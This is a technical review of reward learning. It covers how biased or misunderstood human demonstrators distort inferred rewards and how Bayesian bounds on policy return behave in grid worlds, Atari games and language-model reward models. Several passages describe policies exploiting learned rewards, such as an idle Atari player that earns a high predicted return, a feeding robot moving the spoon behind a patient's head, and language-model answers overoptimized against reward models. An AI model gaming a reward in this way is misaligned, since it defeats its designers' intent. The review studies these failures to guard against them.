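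Perfect behaviour can be uninformative because many rewards lead to the same best action. In a small grid, Chan and colleagues put a reward of 4 beyond a hole and a smaller reward nearby. A rational person detours to the 4 whether the smaller reward is worth 1 or nothing. A person who plans five steps ahead takes the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so their path reveals whether it is. The same thing happened in a driving simulator, where a driver wanted to merge into a lane between two slower cars. The learner considered four rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the cars under all four. A driver who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

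| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss (prior: 1.386) | Typical probability of the true reward | Similarity of estimated to true weights | Return from estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The third column converts the log loss into a probability. The last two columns come from a different method, which produces a single estimate. Returns are scaled so that the best trajectory earns 1 and driving straight at constant speed earns 0. The learner gains no information from watching the driver who plans furthest ahead.

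Chan and colleagues also prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can give complete information about the reward in cases where perfect behaviour gives none. If one option is worth θ and the other nothing, a perfect chooser takes the first for any positive θ. A person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ = 1 and 88% of the time if θ = 2, so a learner can infer θ from the frequency. As in the two-option example, this works only if the learner knows β, which their proof assumes.

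The experiments measured log loss, not performance bounds, but we can infer how a bound would behave in the random problems. There the true reward came from the learner's prior and the likelihood was exactly right, so the calibration argument applies to every bias. A bound set at the 95% quantile of the policy loss would hold at least 95% of the time whether the person was rational, optimistic or short-sighted, and the bias would affect only how tight the bound was. We can't infer the same from the driving results. The simulated driver's trajectory was not random, so Chan and colleagues had to invent a likelihood for it, and the width of the resulting posterior means little.

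### A short-sighted person and a learner that assumes noise

Chan and colleagues then had the learner assume the usual default, Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, whatever the person's real bias. Inference got much worse in both the random problems and the driving simulator. Assuming the wrong model did far more harm than any of the biases had done when the learner modeled them correctly, and the learner could end up worse off than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior.

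They plot these losses without printing the values, and coverage can't be calculated from log loss anyway. If a posterior gives the true reward a probability of nearly 1 in nine data sets out of ten and e⁻⁵⁰ in the tenth, the average log loss is 5, which is worse than the prior's 4.16. A 95% bound would still hold in nine of the ten data sets. A log loss worse than the prior's shows that the posterior sometimes gives the true reward very little probability, but not how often.

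Their example of a myopic demonstrator shows how this happens. A person in the grid could walk to a reward at the bottom or to a more distant one at the top. They plan at most four steps ahead, so they go to the bottom without considering the top reward. A Boltzmann-rational person would do that only if the bottom reward was not much smaller than the top one, so the learner concludes that it was not much smaller.

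In a made-up example, the bottom reward is two steps away and the learner knows it is worth 1. The top reward is six steps away, and the learner gives equal prior probability to values of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The example ignores discounting and treats the whole walk as one choice. With β = 10, a person who sees both rewards goes to the bottom with probability almost 1 if the top reward is 0, 0.5 if it is 1, and 0.00005 if it is 2. After watching one walk to the bottom, the learner gives 67% probability to a top reward of 0, 33% to 1, and almost none to higher values. The robot therefore also goes to the bottom, with a 95% bound of zero on its loss. If the top reward is really 4, the loss is 3.

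The person goes to the bottom whatever the top reward is, so the bound is always zero. It holds only when the top reward is 0 or 1, which gives it 40% coverage. The average log loss is 12.5, compared with 1.6 for the prior, so the example also reproduces the finding that making no inference can be better than making a wrong one. A learner that knew the person plans four steps ahead would learn nothing from the walk, so its posterior would stay flat and its bound would be 3, which always holds.

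Assuming more noise, a sensible precaution against random slips, helps only briefly here. With β = 1, the bound after one walk is 2, which holds in four cases out of five. After ten such walks the bound is zero again, because a noisy person who strongly preferred the top would sometimes go there, and this person never does.

Modelling the right direction of bias matters more than modelling its exact form, at least in these cases. In the simulations of Chan and colleagues, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength often clearly beat the Boltzmann learner. So did one that attributed short-sightedness to a low discount factor when the person planned a fixed number of steps ahead, or the reverse. In the example with two rewards, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.5 values the top reward, relative to the bottom one, at no more than a sixteenth of its worth. Under its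 model, the walk is therefore almost equally likely for all five values, and its bound is correctly 3.

A designer who does not know the type of bias could try to learn it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (Shah et al., 2019) tested this by training a planning algorithm with gradient descent to imitate how the person plans. This sometimes led to better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias did. But the trained planner was less accurate than an exact one, and the resulting loss was much larger than the gain.

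Another option is to lower β only for the choices that a bias probably affected. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this for people's judgements of language-model answers, with β depending on the response as well as the situation. Adjusting β by situation alone would also discount the people who avoided the bias. In the grid, a learner using this method would give little weight to walks that began more than four steps from the top reward, and full weight to those that began close to both rewards. It would get the top reward right if it identified the biased choices correctly.

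A learner can also work without a description of the bias. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), each demonstrator has a declared level of suboptimality, and the learner keeps every reward under which that person loses no more than declared. If the declared limit in the grid is 3, all five values remain possible and the worst-case loss is 3. If the limit is 1, the learner rules out the values 3 and 4, and the bound is wrong if either is the true value. The method therefore doesn't require knowing the form of the error, but it does require a correct limit on its size.

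Guarantees that allow for mistaken experts often make stronger assumptions than they appear to. Villin and colleagues allow an expert to be slightly wrong about the objective, as long as a single reward near the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. The short-sighted person doesn't meet this condition. They behave as if a top reward of 4 were worth less than 1 when it is six steps away, but walk straight to it when it is within four steps. No single value for that reward explains both behaviours. Comparing demonstrations from several layouts can therefore reveal a bias that might not show up in a single layout.

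### Small biases and smooth errors

Chan and colleagues mostly compared correct models of the human with very wrong ones. Hong and colleagues instead increased the bias gradually and recorded how much the inferred reward changed. They had also proved the theorem that bounds reward error by the divergence between real and assumed behaviour. Their learner returned a single best estimate of the reward, and it assumed noisily optimal behaviour in every test but the last.

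Each of the three grid worlds had a distant goal, patches of lava that trapped the agent for no reward, and a nearer waypoint that trapped it for a reward of 1. The worlds differed in where the waypoint was. The goal gave a reward of 3, which the learner had to infer from 64 candidates between 1 and 4, and moves went astray 30% of the time. Hong and colleagues computed exactly how often the simulated person would visit each state instead of sampling demonstrations, so the results contain no sampling error.

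One simulated person underestimated how often moves go astray, and so headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much closer and safe to reach. Another discounted the future too heavily and preferred the waypoint. In both cases, the error in the inferred goal reward rose with the divergence between the person's behaviour and the learner's model, but less than proportionally. On one grid, the same false belief about moves led to a larger reward error than on the others, but the divergence also rose more quickly there. The divergence was therefore a better guide to the reward error than the size of the false belief. However, a designer can more easily state a guess about the false belief than about the divergence.

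Hong and colleagues repeated the test in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position, as a fraction of the screen's width. One simulated pilot misjudged how much acceleration a unit of power gives. Another was still learning, which they simulated by stopping its training early. The reward learner received 10,000 observations at a time, and they repeated each run ten times. The relationship was again smooth.

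For the last test, they collected landings from 10 people and trained one policy to imitate them all. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off-centre. This policy served as the demonstrator, and the learner modelled the demonstrator as a mixture of near-optimal play and the policy itself. The reward error fell as the policy's share of the mixture rose, and no small error in the model led to a very bad inferred reward. The bias comes from real people, but the demonstrator is still simulated, and pooling ten people into one policy averages away the differences between them.

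All these tests measured the error of one estimated number against policy divergence. None of them computed a posterior, a bound or its coverage. A smooth reward error is good news for someone improving a model of the human, but not for someone who relies on a quantile. Imagine that a bias moves the centre of the posterior by 0.1 in the direction that flatters the robot's policy, and that the posterior's standard deviation after n choices is 1/√n. If the estimate varies between data sets by that same amount, a nominal 95% bound has these coverages:

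| Choices observed | Shift, in standard deviations | Coverage of the 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 74% |
| 400 | 2 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6% |

The reward error stays at about 0.1 throughout, which Hong and colleagues would rightly call small, but the bound fails because the posterior becomes narrower than the error. If the bias had moved the posterior's centre the other way, the bound would nearly always hold but never become tight.

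A small error in a reward parameter can also cause a large loss. If a lander's estimate of the pad's position is off by slightly more than half the pad's width, it lands beside the pad and misses the large reward for landing on it. Hong and colleagues measured the distance between positions, so their curves would not show this loss.

### Options the person did not have

A person may also choose perfectly from a different set of options than the one the learner assumes. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never notice a cheaper, fuller pack in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

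Freedman and colleagues classify errors about a person's choice set by how the learner's set relates to the real one and whether the best option across both sets was available to the person. They leave out cases in which the person picks something outside the learner's set, where the learner can tell that its model is wrong and, they suggest, should fall back on a safe policy. In the remaining five classes, the learner cannot detect the error this way.

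The experiment used four 20-by-20 grids with lava, a goal, and a penalty or bonus for each step. The learner knew the weight on the goal and had to infer the other two. For each class and grid, Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of choice sets from the demonstrations that are optimal for at least one reward, which makes 24 runs per class. The simulated person gave the best demonstration in their own set, and the learner interpreted it as a choice from the wrong set. Regret is the return of a robot that used the right choice set minus that of a robot that used the wrong one, both under the true reward, so it is negative when the error helped.

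| Class | The learner's choice set | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | omits some of the person's options | yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | contains all of them and some extra | yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | omits some and contains some extra | yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | contains all of them and some extra | no | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| B3 | omits some and contains some extra | no | 2.06 | 6.38 |

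The median regret was zero in every class, since the wrong posterior often led to the same policy as the right one. The mean of 2.06 for B3 comes from a few runs with large losses, the worst with a regret of 24.7. Performance bounds are meant to warn about such rare, large losses, so the class is clearly dangerous, but the mean is a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 1.3 over only 24 runs.

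Inference goes disastrously wrong when the demonstration is the worst option in the set the learner assumes the person chose from. In one example from Freedman and colleagues, the person can only choose between two poor paths and takes the one that crosses slightly less lava. The learner's set contains that path along with shorter ones that cross less lava. Since the person apparently turned those down, the learner infers that they like lava and long walks, the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues report the reversed posterior and the regret, but not a bound. Under a reversed posterior, a policy that seeks lava looks nearly optimal, so the bound on its regret would be close to zero, and more demonstrations from the same two paths would tighten it.

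For A1 and A2, the average regrets cancel exactly. If the person would give the same demonstration from either set, swapping the two sets turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one, and Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero when both orders are equally likely. The change in the posterior's entropy, a measure of its spread, cancels in the same way. Coverage errors do not cancel. For example, if a 95% bound is too wide in half the cases, where it always holds, and too narrow in the other half, where it holds 70% of the time, it holds 85% of the time overall.

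They advise designers to err towards large choice sets, because extra options tended to make the posterior less confident and helped slightly if the person had the best option. This advice fails in the peanut example. Suppose the dull pack is worth 0.5 more to the shopper than the flashy one. The learner correctly assumes β = 2, starts with a flat prior from −1 to 1 on this difference, and wants a 95% bound on the loss from buying the flashy pack. The shopper has never noticed the dull pack and buys the flashy one every time.

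| Purchases observed | 95% bound on the loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0 |

The true loss is 0.5, so the bound fails from the second purchase on, even though β and the features are right and the learner predicts each next purchase correctly. If the learner had used the correct choice set, which contains only one pack, every reward would explain the purchases equally well and the bound would stay at 0.90. The learner's set belongs to class B2, because it is larger than the shopper's and includes the best option, yet the extra option narrowed the posterior. An extra option widens the posterior if it closely resembles the one the person chose, and narrows it if turning it down would be strong evidence about their preferences. So the average effect in the grid worlds doesn't predict the effect in a particular case.

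A learner can protect itself by allowing for the chance that the person did not see an option. If its prior includes a 10% chance that the shopper never noticed the dull pack, the bound after four purchases is 0.76 and holds. After twenty, the learner is nearly 95% sure that the shopper hasn't noticed it, because even under the strongest preference in its prior, a shopper with β = 2 who had noticed the dull pack would pick it 12% of the time. As with an uncertain β, this works only if the designer thought of the possibility beforehand.

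Freedman and colleagues also tested a bias that people might plausibly have. Their simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, while the learner's choice set also included one path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The posterior was wrong, but also wider than with the correct choice set, and the regret was 0.67. A wide posterior around the wrong reward might still give a bound that holds, but whether it did here depends on the losses in its upper tail, which they did not compute.

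People can also see both options and miss the difference between them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies people who compare items in pairs and notice some differences more easily than others. The standard model for such data, Bradley–Terry, is Boltzmann rationality with two options. In the paper's main example, most people prefer the better item in every pair, but the fitted reward still ranks the items wrongly. Suppose items A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B 55% of the time, and B to C 73%. The difference between A and C is the largest but hard to notice, so they prefer A to C only 55% of the time. If each pair comes up equally often, B wins more comparisons than A, and the fitted reward puts B first. With enough data, the learner's bound on the loss from choosing B falls to zero, but the true loss is 1.

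Unlike the error in the peanut example, this one can be detected from the comparisons. Under any single reward, the log odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A must add up to zero, but here they add up to 1. Xing proves that this test is exact and finds cycles that fail it, beyond sampling noise, in votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of language models. The test can show that the model is wrong, but Xing also proves that comparisons alone cannot separate what people value from what they notice.

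A learner can also be wrong about what the person was trying to do. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Milli and Dragan (2020) compared a learner that assumed the person was teaching when they were only doing the task with a learner that made the opposite mistake. The first always did worse. Their result is about performance, but it suggests that assuming the person is only doing the task is also a cautious default for bounds, since a learner that assumes teaching infers more from each demonstration.

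### Coverage under bias

No simulation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often a bound from a reward posterior holds when the demonstrator is biased. The studies that report coverage use demonstrators who fit the assumed model. Bajgar and colleagues tested 90% intervals on Boltzmann-rational experts, with β given to the learner. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) reports 95% intervals for the value of a policy, which are closer to performance bounds. With 10,000 observations, they contained the true value 97.0% of the time for a fixed policy and 94.3% for a policy computed from the inferred reward. Coverage was somewhat lower with fewer observations. These simulations check the paper's large-sample theory, so presumably the simulated behaviour follows the assumed model.

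The missing experiment would count how often the 95% quantile of policy loss exceeds the true loss, and it would take little compute. Chan and colleagues already compute exact posteriors over 64 rewards in 20 small problems, for eight kinds of bias, under both the correct model of the human and the default one. Solving each problem for each reward would take 1,280 short planning runs, after which the policy losses and their quantiles could be calculated directly. The results would show which biases make a bound unsafe and which only make it loose.

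## Bounds on video-game policies with learned features

In small grids, a learner can solve a decision problem for every candidate reward, and the designer can write down the right features in advance. Neither is possible when the learner's input is the raw pixels of a video game. Brown and colleagues needed more than ten hours on a graphics card to train an Atari agent under a single candidate reward, and standard sampling requires training a new agent for every candidate. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, draws 100,000 rewards in about five minutes on a laptop. It learns from rankings of whole games, which makes the likelihood quick to compute. Its features come from a neural network, which introduces an error that the bound does not account for.

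### Ranking games instead of explaining actions

The learner receives 12 recorded games of varying quality and a ranking of them. It models each comparison between two games with the two-option Bradley–Terry model:

P(D|R) = ∏ exp(β·R(τⱼ)) / ( exp(β·R(τᵢ)) + exp(β·R(τⱼ)) )

The product runs over all pairs in which game τⱼ ranks above game τᵢ, and R(τ) is the total reward over the steps of game τ. The formula contains no Q-values, so the learner can compute it by adding up rewards in games it already has, without working out optimal play.

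With enough demonstrations, ranked bad play can be as informative as good play. In 100 random six-by-six grid worlds with four known features, Brown and colleagues compared learning from ranked random behaviour with learning from the same number of optimal demonstrations. With two demonstrations, the average loss was 1.78 for the policy learned from rankings and 0.04 for the one learned from optimal behaviour. With ten, both losses were about 0.02.

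Twelve games make 66 pairs, and the likelihood treats them as 66 independent judgements. But the 11 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply the other 55. If a person ranked the games once, the likelihood counts some of that evidence several times, which makes the posterior too narrow, as with the robot that recorded every decision ten times. This matters less in the Atari experiments than it would with real people, because the game score supplied the ranking and every label was correct. The learner had no access to the score or the number of lives left.

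### Sixty-four features, trained and then frozen

The network turns four consecutive screen images into 64 numbers, the features φ(s). Brown and colleagues trained it on the same 12 games with five tasks at once:

- infer which button the player pressed between two moments
- predict the features of later moments from the current ones and the player's actions
- estimate how many steps separate two moments of a game
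- reconstruct the screen from the features
- predict which of two game excerpts comes from the higher-ranked game.

They then froze the network, so the reward became a weighted sum R(s) = w·φ(s) with only the 64 weights left to infer. Each game's features need to be summed only once, and testing a new weight vector then takes 12 × 64 multiplications plus evaluating the comparison formula. The sampler ran for 200,000 steps with β = 1 and the sum of squared weights fixed at 1. Dropping the first 5,000 steps and keeping every 20th of the rest leaves 9,750 weight vectors.

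Evaluating a policy is just as cheap. Brown and colleagues let the policy play 100 games and average its total feature counts, which gives a vector Φ of 64 numbers. If the rows of a matrix W are the sampled weight vectors, then

returns = W·Φ

lists the policy's predicted return under every sampled reward. The 5th percentile of this list is the 95% lower bound.

The posterior describes uncertainty about how much each feature matters, but not about the features themselves. If two screens produce the same 64 numbers, every sampled reward assigns them the same value, so the posterior gives zero probability to the person preferring one over the other. A hand-written feature list can also omit something, but a designer can at least read it.

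The results depended heavily on the choice of features. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, an agent trained on the posterior mean reward scored 3,817 points with features from the ranking task alone, 180 with features from the other four tasks, and more than 5,500 with features from all five. The posterior puts all its probability on a single set of features, so it doesn't reflect this sensitivity. The 12 games are also used twice, first to train features that separate them by rank and then to fit weights to the same ranking.

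### A player that does nothing

Brown and colleagues bounded the return of four policies, A to D, saved at successive stages of training on the real score. They also included a policy that never presses a button. In Beam Rider this policy survives until the emulator times out, so a reward that is slightly positive at every step would make it look excellent.

| Beam Rider policy | Predicted mean return | Lower bound | Game score | Steps |
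|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

The mean ranks the idle policy first, and the lower bound ranks it last. Its mean is only about 0.001 per step, a nineteenth of policy D's, but the total is large because the game lasts 99,994 steps. Its 5th percentile is about −0.016 per step, and the length of the game multiplies that too. The bound ranks the policy last because the posterior puts probability on idling being slightly bad as well as slightly good. If the posterior wrongly put nearly all its probability on idling being slightly good, the length would raise the bound instead.

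Something similar happened in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The idle policy never releases the ball. The table also includes an agent trained on the most probable reward, and the last column gives the bounds after the learner received two more ranked games.

| Breakout policy | Predicted mean return | Lower bound | Game score | Lower bound, two more games |
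|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 6.3 | 3.7 | 15.8 | 5.5 |
| C | 10.6 | 5.8 | 27.7 | 12.1 |
| D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 | 17.1 |
| trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 | 289.1 |
| does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 | −13.5 |

The idle policy's bound of 1.0 is twice that of policy A, which scores points, although it is low relative to the idle policy's own mean, as Brown and colleagues describe it. The idle games also lasted only 7,000 steps. The screen barely changes while the ball stays put, so the return should grow in proportion to time. Over the 99,994 steps used in Beam Rider, the bound would have been about 14, higher than policy D's.

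An earlier version of the method gave the opposite result for the idle Breakout policy. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) trained the features on rankings alone and got a bound of −134.9 for that policy, well below policy A's −1.7. They also used a different weight scale and prior, so the features may not explain the whole change. Still, a user of the bound would not expect any of these choices to determine whether it catches a player that does nothing.

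The agent that scored 401 has the worst bound in the table. The best of the 12 recorded games scored 32, so none of them shows a player breaking the upper layers of bricks, and Brown and colleagues suggest that the rankings do not rule out the possibility that only the lower layers should be hit. That caution is reasonable given the data. But someone who picked the policy with the best bound would choose D, which scores a tenth as much as the agent that scored 401. The bounds also rank doing nothing above that agent.

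### What two more rankings changed

Brown and colleagues then added one game by the 401-point agent, ranked above the original 12, and one idle game, ranked below them. The new bounds put all six policies in the right order.

A single label can have this much effect because the differences in predicted return are large. Under the original mean reward, an idle game is worth about 41, while a game like those of policies C and D is worth about 12. With β = 1, the probability that a person would prefer the real game under that reward is roughly e⁻²⁹, or one in four trillion, so one such comparison practically rules out that reward. When returns are summed over thousands of steps, β = 1 describes a nearly infallible judge, not the noisy one it suggests, so a mistaken label would be just as decisive.

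In Seaquest, the idle policy initially had a bound of 842.5, while the best policy that actually played had one of about 25. Adding one ranked idle segment of 3,000 steps to the learner's training data lowered the idle policy's bound to −578.2, but the bound for D, the highest-scoring policy, also fell slightly below those for B and C.

These results support asking a person about any policy with an unusually high mean or a wide posterior. They are weaker evidence for the bound, because the added games came from the policies being tested. The new bounds mostly reproduce what the person just told the learner, and the experiments don't show whether those bounds would catch a policy that exploits the learned reward in a different way.

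### Ranking policies and covering the truth

Brown and Niekum point out that the scale of the true reward is unknown, so the predictions are most useful for comparing policies. We can't check a bound of 31.5 against a score of 2,587 without knowing how to convert between the two scales. Each game also has only one set of rankings, which is not enough to measure coverage. The experiments therefore test whether the bounds rank policies correctly.

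Brown and colleagues compared three Beam Rider policies over exactly 2,000 steps, which allows a rough check of the bounds because length could not favour any policy. An agent trained on the real score got 2,135 points and a bound of 19.5, while an agent trained on the learned reward got 649 points and a bound of 38.1. The second bound is false if one unit of learned reward corresponds to more than 17 points, and the predicted means of policies A to D imply between 28 and 45 points per unit. This is more worrying than the idle policy, because nobody designed the second agent to get a misleadingly high bound. It only optimised the reward learned from the rankings.

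The other check compares the bounds with zero, which is the same in any unit. The idle policy scores zero in all five games that Brown and colleagues tested, so if the true reward is proportional to the score, a valid lower bound can't be positive. The bound is positive in Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Under that assumption it holds in two of the five games, but this 40% isn't an estimate of coverage, since the experimenters knew the true reward and chose the policy because it would be hard to judge. They also treat the zero point as arbitrary, because shifting the reward leaves the ranking likelihood unchanged. That is true when episodes are equally long, but adding a constant to every step favours longer episodes, and the episodes in these games differ in length.

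Game length also distorted the bounds on human play. One of the researchers played Space Invaders in eight styles. Hiding behind a barrier without shooting scored nothing but had a bound of 39.0, higher than the 25.9 for a game that scored 315 by shooting only some of the aliens. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps of each game, the three highest-scoring styles had the three highest bounds.

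### Dropout and ensembles

The appendix compares the sampled posterior with two common substitutes, an ensemble and dropout. The ensemble is five reward networks trained from different random starting points on different excerpts. Dropout trains one network while randomly switching off weights in its last layer, then treats 50 random patterns of switched-off weights as posterior samples. Both methods train the features together with the reward, but only the ensemble's members can differ in their features.

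The table counts how often each method's lower bounds passed two tests across the five games.

| Method | Policies A to D in the right order | Idle policy below all of A to D |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Reward Extrapolation | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| ensemble of five networks | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| dropout | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Bayesian Reward Extrapolation's only ordering error is a near tie in Seaquest. Brown and colleagues rightly stress that the ensemble's bounds are uninformative about ordinary play. In Beam Rider, the ensemble ranked policy D far below policy A. But it was the only method that ranked the idle policy below the others in every game. Its networks may disagree more about unfamiliar situations because their features differ, although this experiment can't separate that from other causes. For example, the idle Breakout games lasted 99,994 steps in this comparison and 7,000 in the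 main one.

Dropout did best on ordinary policies and worst on the idle one. In Seaquest, it gave the idle policy a bound of 10,478.5, while no real player got more than about 320. Brown and colleagues cite Osband's argument that dropout is not a sound approximation to a posterior, because its spread doesn't shrink with more data.

### Rewards that pass every test on held-out comparisons

Later work shows how a wrong feature can go unnoticed. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on 52,326 error-free comparisons in three simulated robot tasks. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

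| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward gave a higher score to the failing robot trained on it than to the successful one. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training examples. The network learned to reward reducing the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which becomes negative once the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. The new comparisons came from the same kind of behaviour as the training data, so they couldn't reveal the mistake.

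A reward posterior could help with this error if it gave weight to both the signed and the absolute distance, because a policy that moved behind the head would then have a low return under some samples and therefore a low bound. But the features would have to distinguish the two distances. Tien and colleagues also hid the food from the reward network in the feeding task, and success fell from 97% to 4% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A robot with the same limited view but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. No posterior over that network's weights could contain a reward that penalises spilling, so spilling would not lower the bound.

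A network may fail to learn a concept even when its inputs contain all the information needed to define it. In the itch task, the inputs included everything that defines a proper scratch, but the network did not learn the concept, even when it was made larger or trained on more data. Performance improved sharply only when Tien and colleagues supplied a feature indicating whether the robot had scratched.

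Learned features can also track the wrong thing. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), robots learned from people's corrections to stay aware of a laptop, but every model linked the feature to the initial positions of the laptop and a cup rather than to the laptop itself. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls such mistaken correlations reward confusion.

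One remedy is to ask people why they prefer something. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who always prefers a large red box to a small blue one, so the comparisons can't show whether size or colour matters. The person adds a short reason, which a frozen language model turns into a direction in the same space as the trajectory features. Training then pushes the reward to explain the preference using the part of the features along that direction. Hwang and colleagues report up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods when the correlations change. The method still produces a single reward without a posterior, and it relies on the language model to represent size and colour differently.

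*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) keeps a posterior over feature weights and directs comparisons towards those that are still uncertain. However, the list of candidate features is fixed in advance, so the comparisons can't reveal a missing feature.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents the closest successor to Bayesian Reward Extrapolation. The method first trains a reward network on a few comparisons and records how its weights move. It then keeps a normal distribution over 200 directions from that movement and updates the distribution after each new comparison. These directions can involve every layer, so the sampled networks can differ in their features as well as in their final-layer weights.

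Zhou and Biyik compared this method with four others, including one that samples only the last layer, on simulated preferences. Its predicted probabilities for new comparisons had the lowest calibration error, although this test covered one task with three random seeds. The method also trained over 40 times faster than last-layer sampling. They did not compute bounds on policy performance and leave using the posterior against reward hacking to future work. The posterior has a single peak around one trained network, so it probably misses networks that explain the same comparisons with quite different features. For tasks with image input, they replaced the raw pixels with features from a pretrained network, because updates take too much computation when the input is that large.

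## Uncertainty estimates in language-model reward models

Nobody can write down a formula for how good a summary or a chatbot's answer is, so developers train a second network, the reward model, on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. It usually starts as a copy of a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025), the same likelihood that Brown and colleagues used for ranked video-game demonstrations.

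Developers then use the reward model in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the language model further so that its answers get higher rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

As with the ranked Atari games, the Bradley–Terry likelihood does not fix the reward's zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the zero can even differ from prompt to prompt.

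### A spread for each answer

Ordinary training produces one set of weights and no posterior. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation, and then approximated a posterior over them. They treated the log-probability of those weights as quadratic around its peak, which gives a normal distribution whose covariance Σ is the inverse of the curvature. If g is the gradient of an answer's reward with respect to the weights, that reward has variance Λ = gᵀΣg. The system then ranks answers by their reward minus k√Λ or kΛ.

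In their test, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which they call the gold model, labelled pairs of answers in place of people. A 70-million-parameter reward model learned from the labels. The language model wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. As the number of answers to choose from (n) grew, the answers the small model scored highest eventually got worse by the gold model's scores. Subtracting the uncertainty penalty reduced this decline considerably.

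With k = 1.645, reward minus k√Λ would be the 5th percentile of one answer's reward if the likelihood were right. It would not bound a policy's return, which averages over many prompts. The uncertainty in that average also depends on how the errors are correlated, which the separate variances don't include. When the rewards of 1,000 answers each have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.03 if the errors are independent and 1 if the answers all share the same error. The posterior over weights captures these correlations because every answer's reward depends on the same weights. One could use it to compute a policy's bound, as Brown and colleagues did for Atari, but Yang and colleagues use it to pick answers.

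More recent Bayesian designs also score one answer at a time. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a posterior over an answer's reward from a few example preferences in the prompt. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) does something similar for an unfinished chain of reasoning.

### Reward models that share an error

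Researchers also train ensembles of language-model reward models, like the ensemble Brown and colleagues tried on Atari, and treat disagreement among the members as uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) trained five models on identical data and varied only the random seed. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and in one version they flipped 25% of them because human annotators disagree about that often. The system chose among up to 12,500 answers using the ensemble's mean score, its lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for variance.

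With flipped labels, answers chosen by the ensembles scored up to about 75% higher on the gold model than those chosen by single reward models. Ranking by the mean still eventually favoured worse answers as n grew, while the two cautious rules did not. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for drift. These results are good, but the gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so if it overrates long answers, long answers count as good ones.

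Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on new comparisons from the same source. On one summarisation task, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time.

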